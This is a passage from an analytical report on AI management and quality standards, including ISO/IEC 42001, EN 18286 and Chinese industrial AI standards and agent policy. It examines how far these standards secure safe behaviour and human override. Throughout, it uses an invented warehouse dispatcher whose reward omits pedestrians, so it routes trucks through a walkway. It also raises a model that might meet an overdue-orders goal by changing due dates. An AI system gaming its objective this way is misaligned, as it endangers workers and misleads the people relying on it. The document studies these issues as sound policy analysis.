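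The choice of tests would remain a weakness, since a provider that has overlooked the walkway will also leave it out of its test plan. A standard could let someone else add to the plan. For the dispatcher, the warehouse operator might contribute 20 situations that the developers do not see in advance. These would be based on what its supervisors and pickers know about the building. If the dispatcher passed all 20, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 14%, which is too high to rule out rare failures. But a dispatcher that takes the 60-metre shortcut 94% of the time would almost certainly fail the first time a supervisor's situation included such a shortcut.

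## What quality management and documentation secure

A warehouse operator that cannot test the dispatcher may ask the software company for a certificate instead. This will most likely be a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which any organisation that develops or uses AI can obtain. Providers of high-risk systems can now also follow EN 18286, the European quality management standard for the AI Act. Both standards mainly cover how a company works, so they protect the pickers only if well-run companies build systems that behave well.

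### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as those of ISO 9001 and form a cycle. Under clause 4, the company identifies the people and rules that affect its use of AI and decides what its management system will cover. The software company could limit the system's scope to its customer service chatbot, so a buyer should check that the scope on the certificate mentions the dispatcher.

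Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 requires the company to assess risks and impacts, choose measures against the risks and set its AI objectives. Clause 7 covers staff, training and documents. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans and repeat the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to measure the results, audit itself and report to top management, and clause 10 requires it to correct failures.

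Annex A supplies 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | A written AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | A way for developers to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | A list of the data, tools and staff behind the model |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | A study of the effects on pickers |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Documented requirements, tests and event logs |
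| A.7 Data | 5 | A record of where the training data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | A channel through which pickers can report harm |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Rules on what supervisors may use the system for |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | A division of duties between vendor and warehouse |

A company decides which controls its risk assessment calls for, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It can also add controls of its own. It then lists the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. It can exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or contract requires it.

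This freedom is sensible up to a point, because a company that only buys AI has little use for controls on training data. But the reasons for an exclusion come from the company's own risk assessment, so a company that overlooks a hazard can also exclude the control that would have revealed it. Control A.8.3, for example, requires a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts. The software company might exclude it, arguing that pickers work for the warehouse operator and can complain to their employer. If its risk assessment lists no danger to pickers, that reason looks adequate. Reports of trucks in the walkway would then reach the shift supervisor but perhaps not the software company.

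### What an auditor checks

Certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which prohibits them from consulting on the systems they certify. The initial audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's documents to judge whether it is ready, then interviews staff and examines records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

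ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit. An auditor who knows only ISO 9001 could otherwise confirm that a validation report exists without recognising that it is poor. The certificate still covers only the management system. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that it does not even cover an individual's competence in AI management.

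Suppose the software company's procedure requires two engineers to approve every retrained model. If the auditor finds a record with one signature, the company has broken its own rule and must investigate and correct the failure. If both engineers signed, the auditor has no reason to object, even if neither thought about pedestrians.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose the company keeps 40 records of changes to its systems, 4 of which lack a required validation, and the auditor picks 5 at random. The chance of missing all four is (36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or 57%. Annual audits make detection more likely over time, and an experienced auditor will pick the riskiest changes rather than choose at random. But a larger sample only helps to find missing validations. It doesn't help to find a missing term in the reward, because the reward looks the same in all 40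 records.

Clause 6.1.4 requires an assessment of the consequences for individuals, so an auditor could ask why an assessment of warehouse software omits the people who walk among the trucks, and the company would have to answer. But if the company had considered them and judged the danger acceptable under its own criteria, the auditor would struggle to identify a breached clause.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the AI Act

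According to adamleonsmith's newsletter article on the European draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that the international standard only partly matched the adopted law. The Office is the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this mismatch led to the request for a separate European standard.

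The JRC's 2024 brief contains the fullest explanation, though it presents its authors' views and not necessarily the Commission's position. It criticises international standards for focusing on organisations' objectives instead of individuals, and the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 fits that criticism. Standards.ie's catalogue entry for the European edition, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), describes the standard as helping an organisation to use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives".

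The criticism is slightly too broad, given the impact assessment under clause 6.1.4. However, that assessment could accurately describe the danger to pickers and still leave the company to decide how much danger to tolerate.

A related problem is the unit of assessment. The JRC paper calls for a view centred on the system or product, from its inception to monitoring after sale, to complement the existing focus on organisations. A company with ten AI products can have one management system and one certificate. Its procedures may be sound overall even though one product has an unsafe design, which an assessment under product law has to detect.

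The most practical obstacle is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose which controls to apply. adamleonsmith points out that a harmonised standard may not leave providers to make arbitrary decisions of this kind. If following a standard creates a presumption that a provider meets the law, a provider that leaves out something the law requires should not gain that presumption. A control for event logs, for instance, cannot be optional when the Act requires logging for every high-risk system.

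The international standard is still of some use to a provider. The JRC's earlier *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. The 2024 brief suggests that the new quality management standard could refer to some of ISO/IEC 42001's clauses. Some of ISO/IEC 42001's governance provisions, such as the duty of top management to establish an AI policy, have no equivalent in the Act, according to the law firm Freshfields.

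### EN 18286: quality as compliance

EN 18286 gives providers of high-risk systems a recognised way to organise the work that Article 17 requires, and it obliges them to do that work for each system. The change is real but more limited than CEN-CENELEC claimed when it announced the standard's publication with the words "This standard changes everything".

The October 2025 draft defines quality as compliance with the Act, so a dispatcher that endangers pickers has a quality problem even if it is very punctual and customers are satisfied. This definition is better for pickers than ISO 9001's focus on customer satisfaction.

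*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides from the certifier BSI, describes the draft standard as having two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 cover the organisation's strategy, management, planning, staff and reviews. Clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system's life cycle, from design and testing to monitoring and incidents, in a pattern close to the quality standard for medical devices. BSI sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in the differences between the two standards, but the draft's contents list supports this division.

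Under Clause 4.4, which has no real counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, the provider must write a strategy for complying with every essential requirement in the Act, such as human oversight or record-keeping. For each requirement, it can use a cited harmonised standard, common specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard, or its own solution. If it uses either of the last two, it must justify its measures and supply objective evidence that they meet the requirement. The software company can therefore choose how to provide human oversight, but it can't omit oversight by arguing that the dispatcher needs none.

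#### What the comparison annex shows

Annex D of the draft EN 18286 matches that standard's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Most of the organisational clauses have a counterpart, but the entries for clause 4.4, on the compliance strategy, and clause 9, on operation and control, are blank. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would do most of its new work on those two clauses and clause 8 to follow EN 18286.

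The draft's clauses match those of ISO/IEC 42001 less neatly than Annex D suggests. Annex D pairs clause 8 with the international standard's "Operation" clause, but the draft's clause sets detailed duties on requirements, verification, validation and technical documentation for each system, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of those subjects to selectable controls. BSI itself rates compatibility as strongest in governance and weakest in product-level controls. Annex D understates the match for clause 9, which it leaves blank, although that clause's section on correcting failures comes largely from clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, as a note in the draft acknowledges.

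Clause 9 requires the provider to monitor each system after sale, control its suppliers and review changes. The provider must also investigate serious incidents and report them to the authorities when a causal link with the AI is established or reasonably plausible. The draft allows at most 2 days for an incident involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. If a truck crushed a picker's foot, the 15-day limit would probably apply. A near miss would not count as a serious incident because there was no actual harm, so the provider would learn of it only through ordinary monitoring.

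Clause 9.3.4 also describes "pre-determined changes", which suit a dispatcher retrained every month. The provider can document in advance what will change, how it will test each new version and what results it will accept. If the plan included the walkway test, the company would repeat it every month without anyone having to remember it. But most of the clause uses "can", so a provider may retrain without such a plan if it meets the general duties on validation and change.

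The European draft is weaker than ISO/IEC 42001 in at least two places. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, while the draft mentions them only among the information that a management review "should" include. The draft also makes a channel for staff to report concerns optional, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires one unless the company justifies excluding it. A developer who suspects that the reward is missing a term may find such a channel more useful than another procedure.

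#### How far the presumption goes

Annex ZA limits what a provider gains. Its entry for risk management applies only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The European standard on risk management is unfinished, so the software company has to demonstrate compliance with Article 9 in another way. The annex also lists Article 17(2), on proportionality to a provider's size, as not covered.

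The provider of an ordinary dispatcher does not need a certificate. Under the Act's internal control procedure, the provider itself verifies that its quality management system complies. Naderi and colleagues state that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment, but this is wrong for an Annex III dispatcher that assigns pickers by their work rate.

A vendor whose software is not high-risk can use the methods in EN 18286, but the result means less. By BSI's count, about 47% of the clauses are fully assessable for such a vendor, 37% need reinterpretation, and 16% depend on duties the vendor does not have. BSI warns in its slides that without clear declarations, "quality" is then almost an empty statement, because the product has few regulatory requirements to meet. A buyer of an ordering agent should therefore ask which requirements the vendor chose to measure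 quality against.

That count appears to follow a later draft, because it includes clauses such as 8.9 and 9.7, which do not exist in the October 2025 text. The committee evidently rearranged the document before publication, so a contract should cite clause numbers only from the 2026 edition.

### Does good process produce good behaviour?

Supporters of management standards make an argument that is plausible at each step. A company's procedures cover the decisions that shape its product, its staff find problems by following those procedures, and the company fixes them. The products improve as a result, and an outside auditor makes sure that everyone does what they claim to do.

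The procedures need to cover the decisions that matter, which for the warehouse dispatcher means the choice of reward. ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft both cover design in general, but neither requires anyone to compare the reward with the results the warehouse needs. A good company might add this step to its own procedures, but another could have an equally long manual without it.

Auditors are best at checking whether staff follow the procedures, and their visits give managers a reason to care about this. However, if engineers fill in the design record the week before an audit, it looks the same as one that guided the design, even though it was written too late to influence any decision.

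Following the procedures brings problems to light only if the company measures the right things. Managers who review only lines picked and late orders will not detect trucks driving among pedestrians, even if they hold the review on time every month. The data must also include near misses.

**The company corrects the cause.** Both standards require the company to look for causes, which is a strength. In the dispatcher's case, however, a company could record the cause as "route not blocked", block the walkway and close the case, even though the reward would still favour other shortcuts.

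If each of these four conditions has an 80% probability of holding, independently of the others, all four hold in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases. In practice they are probably not independent, because a company that takes its procedures seriously is also more likely to measure the right things. In the extreme case where the conditions either all hold or all fail, the probability that all four hold is 80%. The chain therefore provides some assurance but does not replace checking the product. The outcome depends heavily on the weakest condition, which for a learned system is usually coverage of the reward or the choice of measurements.

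#### Evidence from older standards

Older management standards have been in use long enough for researchers to compare certified and uncertified companies. Workplace injuries are a good outcome to study because they are actual harm rather than a measure of a company's paperwork, although companies may under-report them.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted the ISO 9001 standard with similar companies that had not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adopters also had higher survival rates and faster growth in sales and employment.

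Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Using injury data from US workplaces, they estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by about 20%.

Such studies have to separate the effect of a certificate from the kind of company that seeks one. Suppose that warehouses that later get certified start with 4 injuries per 100 workers a year, and other warehouses start with 5. A few years after certification, the figures are 3 and 4.5. A buyer who attributed the whole later difference of 1.5 to certification would overestimate its effect, because the certified warehouses already had 1 fewer injury per 100 workers at the start. Only the remaining 0.5 could be an effect of certification. Attributing even that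 to certification assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

The two results come from different samples and methods, so the exact difference between them means little. Still, they fit the explanation that a management system mostly improves what it is designed to manage. Injuries barely changed under ISO 9001, which is about meeting customers' requirements, but fell noticeably under OHSAS 18001, which is about injuries. If AI standards work the same way, EN 18286 should do more for the pickers' safety than for on-time orders, and the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 will depend on the objectives each company sets.

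There are also reasons to expect AI standards to have a weaker effect. Safety managers can count injuries and know most of the causes, such as unguarded blades and wet floors, but a model's unwanted behaviours are harder to count and can change with each retraining. ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, so no company has held a certificate for much more than one three-year cycle. A convincing study would need to measure outcomes for people or orders, such as near misses per 1,000 truck journeys, before and after certification, and over the same period at similar uncertified companies. Counting the certified companies that have an AI policy would measure only whether they had completed the paperwork.

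### What records are good for

The best case for documentation is that it helps people investigate an accident, even if it did nothing to improve the product beforehand. Suppose a truck injures a picker in a warehouse walkway. The warehouse operator, the software company and an inspector all need to know which model was running, who approved it and what its developers knew. Without records, each company can blame the other, and the developers may not remember.

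The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 would help with each of these questions. Clause 9.1.1 requires the provider to be able to identify the version of the system, connect it with its documentation and trace it to the businesses it supplied. Clause 5.3 requires the provider to assign responsibility for approving risk controls to a specific role. The inspector can therefore link the accident to a version, find that version's test results and identify the role that approved the measures against collisions, which would make it hard for the software company to claim that nobody was in charge of that decision.

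This trail has a gap, because the draft only recommends that the provider link each system version to the specific models and datasets in it. For a dispatcher that is retrained monthly, this link matters most, because the February and March models may choose different routes. The draft does require the technical documentation to reflect all versions of the product, so an inspector could argue that each retrained model is a separate version. A buyer can avoid this argument by requiring in the contract that every model have its own version number.

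The inspector can also ask for documents before anyone is hurt. When an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over the documentation and information that show compliance, including logs under its control. For a high-risk dispatcher, the Act requires that documentation to describe what the system optimises. This record lets an inspector who reads "lines picked minus 0.2 per truck-kilometre" ask how the company accounted for pedestrians. A failure to account for them would be hard to defend.

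Records can also influence behaviour before an accident. A developer who has to sign a rationale for the reward, knowing that an inspector may read it after an accident, has a reason to think about who else uses the floor. The strength of that reason depends on whether inspectors ask for the files and whether they know enough about machine learning to notice a term missing from the reward.

The warehouse operator lacks the inspector's powers, but it can get much of the same benefit by contract. It could require the software company to disclose the terms in the reward formula, report any change to the formula before the next retraining, and keep every version of the model for as long as the dispatcher is in use. The operator should set the retention period itself, because the draft ties that period partly to the system's lifetime "as defined by the provider". With the old models and the logs,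 the operator could rerun the Tuesday of the accident in a simulator and check whether the previous month's model would have sent the truck down the same aisle.

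## Chinese national standards for AI in industry

China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024, so a warehouse operator there can ask its software supplier for the same kind of certificate. According to the foreword, in a rough translation by the vendor ChineseStandard.net, the text is equivalent to the international standard, with minimal editorial changes. The only one it lists is a new title. The market regulator issued the standard on 28 November 2024, and it took effect the same day. Its drafters included Huawei, the robot maker UBTECH and a transmission company of China Southern Power Grid.

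The clauses therefore have the same force as in the international text, and policy B could pass a Chinese audit for the same reasons it could pass a European one, even with its many late orders.

China does not appear to have adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, as a national standard. The nearest national standard is GB/T 46347-2025, which ChineseStandard.net lists under the title "Risk management capability assessment". The title suggests that it rates how well an organisation manages AI risk rather than advising on how to find the risks. A software company could earn a good rating for trained staff and regular reviews and still overlook a risk such as the shortcut through the walkway. Chinese companies can still use ISO/IEC 23894 directly.

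China departs further from the international texts in its documents for particular industries, which belong to a state programme for putting AI to work.

### The programme and its committees

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other agencies set out a plan for AI standards in *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The plan has seven branches: general matters such as terminology and testing, supporting resources such as data and chips, key technologies, products and services, manufacturing, other sectors such as logistics, and safety and governance. The agencies aimed to have more than 50 new national and sector standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards by 2026.

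All three questions could come up in these branches. The machine learning branch includes reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that produced the invented dispatcher. MIIT lists training data, data preparation, model formats and performance evaluation as topics there, but not the choice of a reward. The branch on combining people and machines includes "human-computer coordinated decision-making and control", without specifying whose decision prevails when the two disagree. The governance branch includes evaluation methods for robustness and reliability. The guide is addressed to the committees that write standards, so it places no duty on factories.

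Four committees in the national system under the market regulator share the work on AI standards. TC 28's subcommittee on AI writes general AI standards, and TC 260 has a special group for the security of new technologies. TC 609 deals with data, and a working group of TC 599 deals with AI chips. MIIT has its own committee, MIIT/TC1, which writes sector standards.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that MIIT/TC1 gained more than 800 member organisations and set up eight working groups in its first year. By 30 December 2025, 88 of its standards had passed working group review and 52 more were waiting for the ministry's approval. The national AI subcommittee had by then developed more than 80 national and sector standards and had considerable influence in ISO/IEC's SC 42. SESEC expects the two bodies to interact more and possibly to compete. If both publish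 a test for the same kind of model, a vendor could choose the one that suits its product, so a buyer should ask which test the vendor used.

The market regulator and MIIT are also running a joint plan for 146 national AI standards, according to Zhu (2026), *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*, in the business daily Yicai. The plan includes standards for applying large models in steel, power, construction and transport. It separately lists safety standards for fields including finance, education, health and emergency management. MIIT's vice minister told reporters that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua (2026), *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*. That total does not show how many of the standards concern what a model does.

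### What "AI + Manufacturing" recommends

MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) is the fullest statement of what China wants from industrial AI. Eight government bodies adopted it in December 2025, and MIIT published it in January. By 2027, they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and they want 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 widely used application scenarios and 1,000 model enterprises. They also promise stronger safety governance but set no numerical target for it.

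The opinions are policy, not a standard, and no company can claim conformity with them. But their second appendix gives manufacturers guidelines on much of what a standard would cover, including goals, indicators, model selection, trials and testing. Most of the guidelines encourage companies to act, so they are graded as advice.

**Speed and reliability.** Developers should build models that meet the "real-time, reliability, and safety and security requirements of manufacturing". A real-time system has to respond within a fixed period. The first appendix describes future machines that make adjustments within milliseconds as they mount and test electronic components, and machine tools that sense, learn, decide and act in a closed loop. People cannot approve each decision at that speed, so such machines need built-in limits.

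MIIT's recommendations do not include a way for a person to override or stop a model. The closest measure is that companies should automatically filter an AI application's inputs and outputs and monitor for abnormal outputs. A filter that rejects any furnace temperature above a limit would be a useful safeguard. Filtering would not help in the warehouse, where each route through the walkway looks normal and the danger comes from the number of routes.

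**Goals.** Companies should "rationally set application objectives" and choose measurable indicators for each use. For production, these include overall optimisation efficiency, the share of products that pass inspection, and the rates of missed warnings and false alarms. If the warehouse operator judged the dispatcher by this list, policy B would probably score better, because it picks more and drives less. The production list doesn't include late orders. Response times are listed under marketing and services, where a team working on the dispatcher might not look.

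The two warning rates are the most useful indicators for safety, but they need definitions. In the earlier example, alerts flagged 200 of 20,000 daily decisions and caught 16 of the 20 bad ones, so the rate of missed warnings is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The guidelines do not specify whether the false alarm rate is the share of alerts that are false (184 of 200, or 92%) or the share of good decisions that are flagged (184 of 19,980, or 0.9%). A vendor would naturally advertise the 0.9% figure, even though a supervisor would find that 92% of the alerts they have to answer are false.

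One passage in MIIT's guidelines comes close to addressing the training objective. For production scheduling, it recommends fine-tuning time-series prediction models on a line's historical data to allocate resources and "boost core task efficiency". Such a model normally learns to reduce its error in predicting past data, whereas the company wants to improve on past performance. Suppose one of four production lines stood idle for repairs during half the period in the data. An accurate model would predict low output from that line, a scheduler that relied on the prediction would send it little work, and the next month's data would confirm the prediction. The guidelines do not advise anyone to check that the fine-tuned model improves efficiency.

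**Testing.** Companies should try a model in real production before relying on it, and MIIT encourages them to test industrial large models regularly for hallucination, accuracy and robustness. Hallucination means a model states something false with apparent confidence, such as a maintenance interval that appears in no manual. These tests are worthwhile, but none is a behavioural test, and a trial in real production can miss a shortcut, as the trial with the closed walkway did.

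MIIT also wants a benchmark system with regularly published "authoritative rankings". Rankings help small factories that cannot run their own tests, but they become less informative if developers train for the benchmark.

The guidelines recommend several existing standards to companies assessing their starting point, including maturity models for data management, smart manufacturing and digital transformation. GB/T 45081 is not among the examples, although it had been in force for over a year. This omission matters because the standard requires an assessment of effects on individuals, which is the part most likely to make factory managers consider their workers.

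### The steel documents

Steel is the first industry for which the programme has produced a full set of documents. In October 2026, the market regulator published three guiding technical documents (GB/Z). One is for classifying uses of AI, another covers the data for steel models, and the third is for rating the resulting services. *构建完整闭环 人工智能赋能钢铁行业首批标准发布* (Li, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, describes the three as a complete loop. The official summaries are short, so grades based on them are provisional.

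#### Classifying uses

The scenario classification is for steelmakers that run the whole process from iron ore to steel. It describes typical uses of AI in research and design, process control, operations, business management and the wider industry. According to Li, it should help companies identify and introduce effective AI solutions.

The EU's AI Act also classifies AI by use, but it does so to determine the provider's duties. A steelmaker could use the Chinese list to learn that AI can plan maintenance or set a furnace temperature. The summaries do not mention any ranking of these uses by danger, although a bad maintenance plan may only stop a conveyor while a bad furnace setting could release molten metal. The Chinese document appears not to address model objectives, human override or behavioural testing. It would still be a good foundation for a safety document, because a committee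 could list the harm that a failure could cause in each use.

#### Preparing data

The dataset document covers how to structure a dataset, collect and clean raw data, combine it with expert knowledge, form training samples and keep the data secure. No summary mentions objectives, override or tests of a model's behaviour. But if engineers train a model to copy experienced furnace operators, a rule about which records to include effectively governs the model's objective too.

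Data cleaning can also remove the cases that matter for safety. Suppose a steelmaker has 10,000 furnace records, and 20 of them come from near-accidents with unusually high temperatures. A common cleaning rule discards the most extreme 1% of values as probable sensor errors. That removes 100 records, possibly including all 20 near-accidents. If so, the dataset would contain fewer errors, but the model could not learn what operators did to prevent a disaster. A standard could sensibly require someone who knows the furnace to examine extreme values before anyone deletes them. This process requirement would take little effort to follow, but it is unclear from the summaries whether the document contains one.

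#### Rating a service

The maturity assessment is the most directly relevant to testing. It contains a framework of service capabilities, indicators, rules for assigning levels and assessment methods. Neither Li's summary nor the one in Zhao's (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua, *人工智能赋能钢铁行业相关国家标准发布*, lists the levels or what is scored at each one. The standard is probably related to GB/T 45288.3-2025, which has almost the same name but covers large models in every sector. ChineseStandard.net shows only the title of GB/T 45288.3-2025.

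"Service capability" could mean how well a model performs, how well the supplier supports it, or both. A high level would mean little for safety if it mainly reflected fast technical support. The rule for combining scores matters just as much. In this invented example, level 4 requires an average of 80 out of 100.

| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 95 |
| Deployment | 95 |
| Accuracy | 90 |
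| Customer support | 90 |
| Behaviour when a shortcut is available | 40 |
| Average | 82 |

The service reaches level 4 although it usually takes the shortcut. If the rules also required at least 60 in every area, it would fail. A steelmaker offered a "level 4" model should therefore ask for the separate scores and the rule that combines them. Both should be easy to provide, since the assessor needs them to assign the level.

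The summaries describe a loop in which a company selects a use, prepares the data and rates the service, but never has to decide what the model should optimise or who may overrule it. The full texts may address this, most plausibly in the maturity assessment's indicators.

### Beyond the steel models

More steel standards followed within two weeks. CCTV News's *钢铁智能制造相关国家标准发布 让智能体系建设有章可循* (2026) summarises three national standards, on smart scrap plant design, digital twins and coordinating several sites. The third is the most similar to the warehouse dispatcher, because it covers software that coordinates quality, production, logistics, spare parts and performance across a company's plants. According to the summary, it defines the software's layers, functions and integration, mainly to avoid duplicated work and incompatible systems. The summary does not mention how the software should weigh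 punctual delivery against output, or whether a plant manager can reject its plan.

A digital twin is a computer model that tracks the state of a real plant, and it would be an excellent place to test how software behaves. Engineers could make a dangerous option available in the twin and count how often the software chooses it, without putting anyone at risk. The summary describes requirements for building the twin's models but none for using the twin to test behaviour.

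Chinese experts also led the first international guide to smart manufacturing in steel, with colleagues from countries including Japan, the Netherlands and France. Liu (2026), in *全球首个钢铁行业智能制造国际标准发布*, reports that ISO's steel committee took on the project in August 2023. The guide covers design, equipment and production, with modules for planning, coordination, quality, maintenance, logistics and energy. It separates basic functions from more advanced ones for the future. If a later edition listed a working human override among the basic functions, it could influence steelmakers outside China, although the guide would still be only advisory.

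Other industries have less. The 146-project plan names large-model standards for power and transport as categories. The 2024 guide has a "smart logistics" branch but does not describe what it should contain. The general counterpart for factories is MIIT's *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024版）* (2025), a guide to the smart manufacturing standards system, issued with the national standards administration in March 2025. Like the AI guide, it organises the writing of standards.

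The market regulator's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (GB/T 45288.2, 2025) covers the testing of large models in any sector. Its table of contents lists metrics for how well a model understands and generates material, followed by test methods and datasets. A factory could use such metrics to choose a model that reads sales orders correctly, but they would not show whether the same model, asked to eliminate overdue orders, would schedule the work or just change the due dates.

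The grades below refer to the training objective, a person's power to override the system, and tests of its behaviour.

| Document | Basis for the grade | Objective | Override | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 guide to AI standards | Full text | Silent | Silent | Silent, but plans standards on it |
| "AI + Manufacturing" opinions | Full text | Advises, mainly on efficiency | Silent | Advises, on accuracy and robustness |
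| GB/T 45081-2024 | ISO/IEC text that it reproduces | Silent, but requires company goals | Advises | Process requirement, in a control that companies can exclude |
| Steel: scenario classification | Official summaries | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Steel: dataset requirements | Official summaries | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Steel: maturity assessment | Official summaries | Unclear | Unclear | Has indicators, content unclear |
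| Steel: multi-site coordination | Official summary | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### Adoption first, safety elsewhere?

These standards may have so many gaps because they exist to spread the use of AI, an aim that the officials who publish them state openly. Zhao reports that the three steel documents should help the industry use AI on a large scale. Chen (2026), in *工信部：将加速“人工智能+”系列标准落地工业、交通、医疗*, reports that Fan Bin, an MIIT official, wants standards to move from the "laboratory" to the "production line", and that the ministry plans to select exemplary products that show the benefits of following them.

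Standards for smart manufacturing have moved in the same direction. According to SESEC, a 2025 research report led by the China Electronics Standardization Institute divides their history into three stages. The first, from 2015 to 2017, focused on overall design, and the second, up to 2023, on connecting systems. Since 2024 the emphasis has been on measurable economic benefits for companies. The report lists three main challenges, none of which is safety: too few applications in industry, standards that take longer to write than the technology takes to change, and limited international influence.

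A standard meant to promote AI adoption can still improve safety indirectly. For example, a common data structure would help a steelmaker compare accidents across plants that record temperatures in incompatible formats. But a committee whose success depends on the number of AI applications has little reason to add requirements that could delay them.

One defence of leaving override clauses out of dataset standards is that safety belongs in other documents. The 2024 guide gives safety its own branch, which covers the whole life cycle of AI products, systems and applications, and TC 260 has a group to write standards on the security of new technologies. Fan's first priority for new standards was privacy, risk control and safety ethics. Europe also divides the work, with stop buttons in machinery standards and quality management in EN 18286.

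That is a fair defence of each document's silence, but it is enough for a factory only if a safety document covers the factory's system. The best-known candidate is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The Chinese contents list has chapters on training data, models and safety measures, and informative appendices on the risks in training data and generated content and on ways to assess safety. These suit a chatbot that answers steelworkers' questions, but a dispatching system produces routes, and the danger is where it sends the trucks. According to the introduction to the English translation, the stricter measures may also be unenforceable while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

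Manufacturing is also missing from the fields that Zhu names for separate safety standards, although the list is not exhaustive. MIIT intends to develop standards for classifying, evaluating and responding to AI risks in industry. For now, the reply relies partly on unfinished documents.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, argues for connecting safety more closely to development. Its report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says that industry can develop sustainably only if a "safety core" is part of the "flywheel" of development, in which new technology and new uses drive each other. The steel documents could easily make this connection by requiring a service to pass a relevant safety standard, including a test of whether operators can override it, to receive any maturity level above the lowest. The committee would not have to write the safety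 clauses itself, and suppliers that wanted to advertise a high level would have a commercial reason to follow them.

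## Chinese rules on agents, robots and human control

A Chinese policy paper on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software, gives users the final say over what an agent does. This is China's clearest statement on whether a person can overrule an industrial AI system. No national standard published so far appears to turn that principle into a function an assessor could test. The standards on agents deal mainly with how agents identify themselves and work together, and a mandatory safety standard is still in development.

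### The user's final say

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued the paper, a set of implementation opinions, on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the paper as part of the national push to spread AI through the economy. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), a bilingual text of the official press briefing, a CAC official lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour among the risks that prompted it.

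Point 6 concerns who decides. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, there should be clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent can make alone. Users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them. For an agent that issues production orders, a factory might draw the boundaries like this:

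| Kind of decision | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | Changing a delivery date promised to a customer |
| Needs authorisation | An order worth more than 100,000 yuan |
| Left to the agent | A repeat order for a standard part |

The principle covers every agent, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems. But the opinions don't assign any particular decision to a class, so a factory could leave all three decisions to the agent and still claim to have drawn clear boundaries.

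People also need time to exercise final authority. Suppose the agent issues 500 orders in a 16-hour day, or one every 115 seconds, and a cutting machine starts on each order at once. The machine will have cut the steel by the time a planner objects. If the software held every order for five minutes first, two or three orders would be waiting at a time, and the planner could still cancel them. The opinions do not call for such a delay.

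The word "user" is also hard to apply in a factory. The CAC official's examples are phone assistants, managers for personal devices and cloud agents, where the person who gives the instructions often bears the result. In a factory, the user could be the planner or the company. A line worker who has to stay late because of the agent's orders is probably neither, and so has no say under point 6.

### Policy, with two levels of control

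Like the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, the agent opinions are policy, not a standard. The English translation often uses "shall", but mostly to tell public bodies what to do. Some of the most relevant passages are about research. For example, point 2 in the version from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, calls for tools that can detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour, but a vendor that sells an agent without such tools has not broken a rule.

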